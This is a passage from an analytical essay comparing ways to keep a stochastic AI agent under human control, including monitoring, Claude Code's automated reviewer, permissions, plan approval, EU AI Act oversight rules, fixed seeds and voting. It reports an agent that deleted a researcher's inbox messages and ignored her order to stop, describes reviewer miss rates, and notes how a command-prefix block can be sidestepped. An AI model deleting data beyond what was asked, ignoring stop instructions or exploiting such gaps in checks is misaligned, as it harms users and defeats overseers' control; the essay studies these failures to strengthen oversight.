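A monitor lets the agent act without waiting for approval, watches what it does and interrupts when something looks wrong. If the monitor falls asleep, the agent carries on, whereas an agent that needs approval would stop. The two designs score alike on Douer and Meyer's measure despite this difference.

Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that an ordinary person can't help losing focus. A system that rarely fails also encourages what Parasuraman and Manzey, two psychologists they cite, call "learned carelessness". And a rule meant to make overseers careful, such as requiring a report each time they overrule the system, may make them too timid to overrule it.

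Even an attentive monitor needs enough time. The share of the risk that monitoring removes is the chance that the person is watching, times the chance that a person who is watching recognises the danger, times the chance that stopping then takes effect before the harm is done. If Owen watches half the time, would recognise the deletion 80% of the time, and would then be quick enough in one case out of four, the share is

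$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.1$$

Mara's risk would fall from 2% to 1.8%, which is slightly worse than with the average human approver. Most servers can delete a folder in well under a second, so one in four is probably optimistic. Monitoring suits harm that builds up slowly or that someone can undo. The Claude models in Anthropic's security tests worked for 10 hours or more, so a person who was watching and understood what was happening would have had plenty of time to stop them.

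The monitor also needs authority over the agent, beyond the ability to send it messages. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A control that ends the program from outside doesn't depend on the model's obedience, but shutdown instructability, discussed earlier, also requires the person to know when to use that control.

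When all of this is in place, monitoring passes the intervention-based test. It passes the counterfactual test only for commands the monitor could have stopped in time, so an investigator would need a record of when each command started, appeared on the screen and took effect. A monitor who sees a dangerous command and lets it run controls that omission, as Owen did. An approver is more deeply involved, because the command could not have run without her click.

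Experienced users seem to prefer monitoring an agent to approving each action. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when needed, rather than users simply giving up oversight.

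That may be right, but people usually interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that users are steering the work, but not how many dangerous commands users would catch. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) raises the possibility that developers who watch and interrupt review approval requests less closely. If so, a company that uses both designs can't simply add their benefits together.

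### A reviewer that isn't a person

Claude Code's automated reviewer is a language model that checks commands before they run. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary rules let low-risk actions through without review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For anything else, the reviewer makes a quick decision, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
3. If it decides to block, it considers the command again, this time reasoning about it at length.
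4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to a person.

In Anthropic's first tests, the quick decision wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. Together they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. (The 11% it missed in August came from a different set of commands.)

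The reviewer receives the operator's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the commands' output, which might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. As a result, it may miss the fact that Mara's records have no other copy, and it would have to judge the deletion mainly by whether she had asked for it. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of some code, and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The reviewer should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some extra facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

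Such a reviewer gives Mara more control, rather than only making her safer, if its decisions follow her wishes. We can test this by changing what she wants. If she clearly asks the agent to delete that folder, the reviewer should treat the deletion as authorised and allow it. Its decisions on deletions are meant to vary with her reasons, as the tracking condition requires. But it is meant to block the agent from sending secrets to an outside site even if she asks, so she would have to turn it off or run the command herself. When it blocks that command, it tracks the reasons of its designers, or of a company that has added its own rules. This can still count as human control under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, though not as control by Mara.

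In most of the mistakes that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, it treated a general request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. So the reviewer was weakest at judging consent, the part of its job that would let the operator use it to control the agent.

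Turning the reviewer on removes 89% of the risk under instruction A, and by the intervention-based test this power belongs to whoever controls the setting. Once the reviewer is on, Mara's choice of instruction has less effect. Switching from A to B would then lower the risk by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.9, although that is still 95% of the remaining risk. The reviewer seems to add safety at every command, but to add control mainly when somebody decides to use it and sets its rules. That person is like the woman who had a chip fitted to keep her to her own judgements. She can be responsible for what the chip does because she chose to have it, even though she doesn't guide each refusal.

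An investigator could test whether the reviewer would have saved these records by showing it the saved command. But the reviewer is also a model, and its answer may vary. Yan had a model classify 10 difficult and 10 clear tools by their consequences, ten times each. It labeled the type of action inconsistently for 5 of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones. A single verdict is weak evidence in a borderline case, so the investigator should ask many times.

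Much of the protection can disappear if the reviewer refers suspicious actions to people instead of blocking them. In another part of Yan's study, a model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the 44 people in that group, who approved 46% of them. If Mara's reviewer had referred the 89% of deletions it recognised, and people had approved 46% of those, her risk would have been about 1%, five times the risk if the reviewer had blocked them. People in Yan's study felt highly in control under every design, including one that blocked fewer of the unrequested actions than the others, so an operator's feeling of control is poor evidence that she has it.

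Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with its figures if the reviewer knows the system and carefully reads only a few commands, because the 13.6% comes from people who were checking a stream of mostly harmless commands.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that clears disk space for a small company would probably fall outside this category.

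Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
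- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The last two requirements closely resemble the intervention-based test, since they concern what the overseer can change. The others are mostly about knowledge. The list doesn't require anyone to show that a different decision would have prevented a particular harm, or that the overseer's choices explain a given share of the outcomes. It also doesn't require approval of every action, which is sensible given how people respond to long streams of prompts.

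One rule is closer to the counterfactual test. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the organisation using it generally can't act on the match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can prevent the action alone, so each has a degree of responsibility equal to 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

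Owen could meet every condition on the list and still be looking at his phone. Only the requirement about automation bias addresses this inattention, and knowing that people over-rely on machines won't help a reviewer much on her sixtieth prompt. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The Act also requires oversight by "natural persons", so an automated reviewer could help a human overseer but not replace one, even if it blocked more dangerous commands than the human did.

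No provider has to comply with these rules yet. They were due to apply to the uses listed above from 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review, but an amendment that took effect a few days before that date postponed them. Under the current text on EUR-Lex, they will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU product law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

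## Setting limits in advance and changing the randomness

Approval, monitoring and automated review all deal with commands the agent has already sampled. Mara could instead decide what the agent may do before it starts. She could also change how it samples commands, or have it sample several times and use the results differently.

### Writing an agenda

Some harms only show up across many actions. Baum and colleagues (2026) examine the research leader whose agent keeps declining students' requests for supervision. Each refusal is reasonable, perhaps because the slot is taken or a collaborator asked first. But students tend to write at short notice, so over a week they lose out far more than anyone else. Someone who carefully reviewed each refusal would probably have approved them all.

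Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the person the agent works for writes a normative agenda before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. For instance, the research leader could write that supervision matters more than interviews, and that the agent must ask her before turning down the same student a second time.

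She won't think of everything at the start, so she regularly inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. Inspection can also show her priorities she never wrote down. She may only realise how much she cares about putting students first when she sees the week's refusals together.

Managers have long set goals for their staff and checked the results afterwards. But a manager can also ask a new employee whether they see why a goal matters and judge the answer, and the employee learns a lot from coworkers. Baum and colleagues think neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the reasons have to be written down.

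They describe four ways this can fail, which we can apply to Mara:

| Failure | How it could lose the records | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Mara's agenda doesn't mention files that have no other copy | Mara |
| Translation | It does, but the software gives the agent a list of protected folders that leaves out the records | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the right rule and deletes the records anyway | The provider |
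| Inspection | Earlier logs show the agent deleting such files, but nobody reads them | Mara, or the provider if the logs are unreadable |

(Under strict answerability, Mara may owe the customers an explanation even when the fault is the provider's.)

When an agent samples its actions, an investigator can't tell from one deletion of the records which failure caused it, and would have to repeat the task on copies of the server. If the agent deletes the records in nearly every run, the rule probably never reached it in a usable form. If it deletes them once in a thousand runs, the rule seems to work, though the agent occasionally breaks it.

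One objection is that an agenda gives people an illusion of control. A company could write a thoughtful document, schedule inspections and file the reports without any of this affecting what the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this risk but reply that people can at least detect the pretence, because a real agenda contains actual reasons, people can compare the agent's behaviour with it, and the person the agent works for must answer for harm whether or not she went through the formalities. They also think that present agents probably don't meet the technical requirements of anticipatory oversight, such as promptly adopting a revised agenda, and that high-risk uses should wait until they do.

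Mara can more directly test their requirement that the agent's behaviour change when the agenda changes. She could run the agent 500 times on copies of the server without the rule about irreplaceable files, and 500 times with it. If the rule works as well as instruction B, she should see about ten deletions without it and usually none or one with it. If the numbers are about the same, the rule isn't working.

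An agenda that passes this check also passes the intervention-based test. It improves tracking too, because the agent responds to a reason it would otherwise have neglected. On the counterfactual test it does no better than an ordinary instruction, because every random draw still happens after the agenda is set. Its share of the variance depends, as usual, on how often people change it.

### Instructions and permissions

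Instruction B makes the agent unlikely to delete the records, but the agent still can. Mara could instead remove the agent's permission to change that folder. The operating system would then block the command, whatever the model generated.

Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, where permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions only affect what the model tries to do. Jarmak makes the same point about an incident in which a single failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. A warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. A backup wouldn't have helped Mara much either if the agent could have erased it too.

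If an operator denies Claude Code a whole tool, the model no longer sees that tool. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, is weaker because it misses the same command with an option between the two words. Anthropic therefore says that such a rule isn't a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and websites that a command can reach. According to course slides from UT Austin, these limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. However, the University of Vermont says that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files, so an operator may need both permission rules and a sandbox.

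Suppose Mara's permission has no gaps. It removes all of the 2% risk, so it passes the intervention-based test more clearly than instruction B does. It also passes the counterfactual test, whatever we assume about the sampling noise. When the risk under the alternative is zero, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of necessity are both 100%. If the agent deletes the records without the permission in place, we can be certain that the permission would have prevented this in that run.

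The variance-based test misses all this. If Mara turned the permission on for half of her runs, the permission setting would explain only about 1% of the variance in outcomes. If she always kept it on, it would explain none.

Tracking is more complicated. The permission protects the folder whether it holds the only copy of the records or there are three other copies and deleting it would be sensible. By the probabilistic test of responsiveness used earlier, the restricted agent doesn't respond at all to whether a backup exists. Mara does, if she set the permission because there was no other copy and would lift it if there were one. This distinguishes the permission from top-p sampling, which also makes some actions impossible, but not for anyone's reasons.

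A permission also needs something the software can check, such as the name of a folder. Mara can protect the customer records with a permission only if she remembers they are on the disk. Instruction B covers files she has forgotten about, because it describes what makes a file worth keeping. It makes sense to use a permission for the few things she knows she can't lose, and an instruction for everything else.

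People often use permissions to give agents more freedom. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many had allowed any code written in a language such as Python, which in effect allows nearly everything. Claude Code now suspends these broad rules while its automated reviewer is on.

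### Approving a whole plan

An operator can approve a plan for the task, which is more specific than a general agenda but broader than a single command. Anthropic's documentation describes a plan mode in Claude Code, in which the agent explores the files and writes a proposal. The software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in some sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can rewrite the plan before approving it or have the agent keep planning.

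People engage with plans much more than with permission prompts. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan comes before the work starts, when changing course is easy, and it shows what the commands are for.

Users also reject plans because they want a neater solution, and Anthropic's figure doesn't separate the reasons, so we shouldn't read the 39% as a rate of catching danger. A plan to "remove old exports and clear the cache" may also not show that the agent will count the customer records as an old export. If the danger were visible in half of the plans that lead to a deletion, and Mara spotted it 80% of the time when it was visible, her risk would fall from 2% to 1.2%.

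That would still be worth her time. The expected loss under instruction A was 48 minutes of work, so spending five minutes on the plan saves time on average if it removes a little over a tenth of the risk.

In Claude Code, approving a plan switches the session to a different permission mode but doesn't turn the plan's steps into permissions. The plan then works like a detailed instruction, and the agent samples every command that carries it out. Plan approval is therefore weaker on the counterfactual test than approval of a command. If Mara approves a harmless plan and the agent departs from it, she can't be sure that refusing the plan would have led to a better run, because another plan might have ended in the same mistake. On the intervention-based test, her power depends on how informative the plans are. Plan approval can also improve tracking, because she can add a reason that the agent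 missed, such as a note that the records have no other copy.

### Removing the randomness

An operator who controls the software can remove the randomness from the agent's actions in two ways. She can make the model take its top-scoring token every time, using the fixed-order arithmetic described at the beginning. Or she can leave sampling on and reuse one seed, so that the same input always gets the same draws.

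Always taking the top token isn't necessarily the safest course. If the top token has a 99% chance at every step of a 1,000-token run, the run that takes it every time has a probability of only about 0.004%. So that run could be unsafe even though 98% of Mara's sampled runs are safe.

Fixing the seed is a similar gamble. If Mara picks a seed without trying it, there is a 2% chance that it will delete the records every time she repeats the job in the same conditions. If the hosting company ran the job on 1,000 servers that look identical to the agent, with a separate random seed for each, it would lose around 20 sets of records. If it used one seed for all of them, it would have a 98% chance of losing none and a 2% chance of losing all 1,000. The average loss would still be 20, but the variance of the total would be a thousand times larger.

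Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic output should not be the default goal at all. They distinguish three kinds of stability:

- *Bitwise determinism:* the output is exactly the same every time.
- *Distributional reproducibility:* individual outputs vary, but their frequencies stay the same.
- *Semantic stability:* the wording may vary, but the meaning or the result doesn't.

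Researchers found that testing a model with single deterministic runs underestimates rare, dangerous outputs, which show up when testers sample many times and vary the prompt's wording. Determinism also makes an attack reliable, because a prompt that triggers a harmful output once will do so again.

This is a good argument against relying on one deterministic test, but a tester can also try many wordings on a deterministic agent. Repeatability also helps people fix a fault, not just exploit it. For Mara, distributional reproducibility matters most, because her choice between A and B is based on the figures of 2% and 0.1%, which are useful only if the frequencies stay stable from day to day.

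Determinism clearly benefits her if she can copy the server exactly, because she can rehearse the clean-up on the copy and know that the live run will do the same thing. She can check what the agent removed and run it for real only if she is satisfied. But fixing the seed protects her only if she makes this check and is willing to try another seed when she doesn't like the result.

A deterministic agent passes the variance-based test if low variation counts as control. If the test instead measures Mara's share of the variation, the result depends on the server. Her choice explains all the variation on a server where instruction A leads to the records being deleted and B doesn't, but there is no variation to explain where neither does. Adding "please" to an instruction might also happen to explain all the variation on some server. On the counterfactual test, determinism means there is always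 a definite answer about what would have happened under another instruction, but that answer might be that the records would still have been lost. Determinism adds nothing on the intervention-based test, because switching from A to B still lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points over many servers and seeds.

Fixing the seed also doesn't improve tracking. The indifferent agent from earlier deleted the records in 2% of runs, whether or not another copy existed. With a fixed seed, it would most likely keep them every time, even when a second copy made deletion sensible. Mara could predict this agent perfectly, but it would still ignore whether another copy existed, which is the only fact that matters here.

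### Saving the draws for later

A company that only wants to know afterwards what made the difference can still let the agent sample freely. It can save the sampler's state at each token, along with the other records needed for an exact replay. This applies whether the sampler uses the Gumbel-max method or an ordinary draw.

Stored states don't change any probability, so Mara's risk stays at 2%. They provide the evidence needed for the counterfactual test, but they don't help with the other two tests or make the agent more responsive while it runs. They can help people revise an agenda, since an investigator can replay a loss with a proposed new rule in place. She should also try the rule in many fresh runs, because a rule that happens to prevent one loss may be no safer in general.

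Operators who rent a leading model often can't use either design. According to Anthropic's guide to moving to Claude Opus 5, the service returns an error if a request sets the temperature or top-p to a non-default value. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 models also rejected the temperature setting. Some companies offer a seed. Cohere documents one for its models and gives an example in which two identical requests return the same text. But Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warned that outputs could differ even when the seed and the system's reported configuration were the same.

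Replay from a changed step is also difficult because each block of the model's reasoning is valid only with the exact text that came before it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. If an investigator changes Mara's instruction but keeps the reasoning that followed, the service rejects the request unless the investigator has set it to drop the reasoning and continue. The investigator can start again from the changed instruction, but this produces new random draws, so she is back to comparing rates.

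### Taking a vote

Mara can also reduce the effect of an unlucky draw by drawing more than once. Suppose the agent does the job three times on separate copies of the server, and the software removes a folder from the real one only if at least two of the three runs removed it. If each run has a 2% chance of deleting the records and the runs are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012$$

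or about 0.12%. Three careless runs and a vote are therefore almost as safe as one run with the careful instruction.

However, the three runs share a model, an instruction and a set of files, so they may also share their mistakes. If the records are in a folder called "old_exports", all three may misjudge it in the same way. The benefit depends on where the 2% comes from:

| Source of the 2% risk | Risk after a vote of three |
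|---|---|
| Random draws only | 0.12% |
| Half from draws, half from servers on which the agent always deletes the records | 1.03% |
| Only from servers on which the agent always deletes the records | 2% |

Adding voters doesn't solve this, because when the agent makes the same mistake more than half the time, a larger vote makes that mistake more likely.

Voting also needs randomness. In self-consistency, a model works through a problem several times and the software takes the most common answer. Joshi and colleagues found that such methods did much worse with deterministic decoding, because the model then produced only one line of reasoning. Three identical runs would give Mara the same answer each time, so she would gain nothing by taking a vote.

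A vote can strengthen an agent's response to reasons only if the agent already responds to them. The attentive agent is 58 percentage points more likely to spare the records when no other copy exists, and a vote of three raises that difference to about 65 points. The vote makes the indifferent agent's deletions rarer, but they remain equally likely whether or not a backup exists.

On the intervention-based test, whoever turns voting on can remove up to 94% of the risk, much as with the automated reviewer. Voting also provides useful evidence for the counterfactual test. If two of the three runs deleted the records, a rule requiring all three to agree would have saved them on that occasion. Voting does badly on the variance-based test because it makes losses so rare that Mara's choice between A and B explains only about 0.06% of the variance, down from 0.9%.

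### Choosing among candidates

Nobody has looked at the results during this voting. The software could show Mara the three finished clean-ups, with a list of what each one removed, and let her pick one.

This gives her most when the reasons don't settle the matter. Recall the case in which the agent could free the space by deleting either the marketing team's old videos or the engineers' old test results. Suppose it is equally likely to choose either, and Mara would rather keep the videos. Here is how likely each design is to give her what she wants:

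| Design | Chance that the videos survive if she wants to keep them | Chance if she would rather keep the test results |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled run | 50% | 50% |
| A fixed seed, chosen blindly | 50% | 50% |
| A vote of three | 50% | 50% |
| A choice among three candidates | 87.5% | 12.5% |

She gets her way unless all three candidates go against her preference, which happens one time in eight whichever outcome she prefers. The agent is as random as before, but her preference now changes the probability of each outcome by 75 percentage points, so the design passes the intervention-based test. If she is equally likely to have either preference, her preference explains 56% of the variance in the outcome, which is an unusually good result on the variance-based test.

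A deterministic agent would have given Mara the same clean-up three times. Its behaviour would be easier to predict, but it would delete the videos or the test results regardless of what she thought about either team. With several different candidates, the sampler produces the options and Mara chooses one for her own reasons. She can then tell the marketing team why it kept its files and the engineers didn't, which she couldn't do when the agent drew only one option. So tracking improves, although the agent itself is no more responsive than before.

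She could have put her preference in the instruction, often with less effort, but she would have had to know beforehand that the choice would come up. She becomes aware of the choice when she sees the candidates.

The design also does well on the counterfactual test if she chooses among finished results. No random draw comes between her choice and the outcome, and she can still inspect the clean-ups she rejected. If she chooses among written plans instead, the agent has to sample again to carry one out, and the problem with plan approval returns.

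Choosing among three candidates protects the records no better than approving commands does, unless the candidates make the danger easier to see. At least one of the three will delete the records about 5.9% of the time, so Mara sees a dangerous option more often than with a single run. If she recognised such options as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's study did dangerous commands (13.6%), and otherwise picked at random, her risk would be about 1.7%, the same as with a person approving commands. She may well do better, because a folder missing from one list but present in the other two stands out, and software can highlight the difference.

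But comparing three lists takes effort, and the fatigue that affects people who approve commands could affect her too. If she starts always taking the first candidate, she is back to a single draw and a 2% chance of losing the records.
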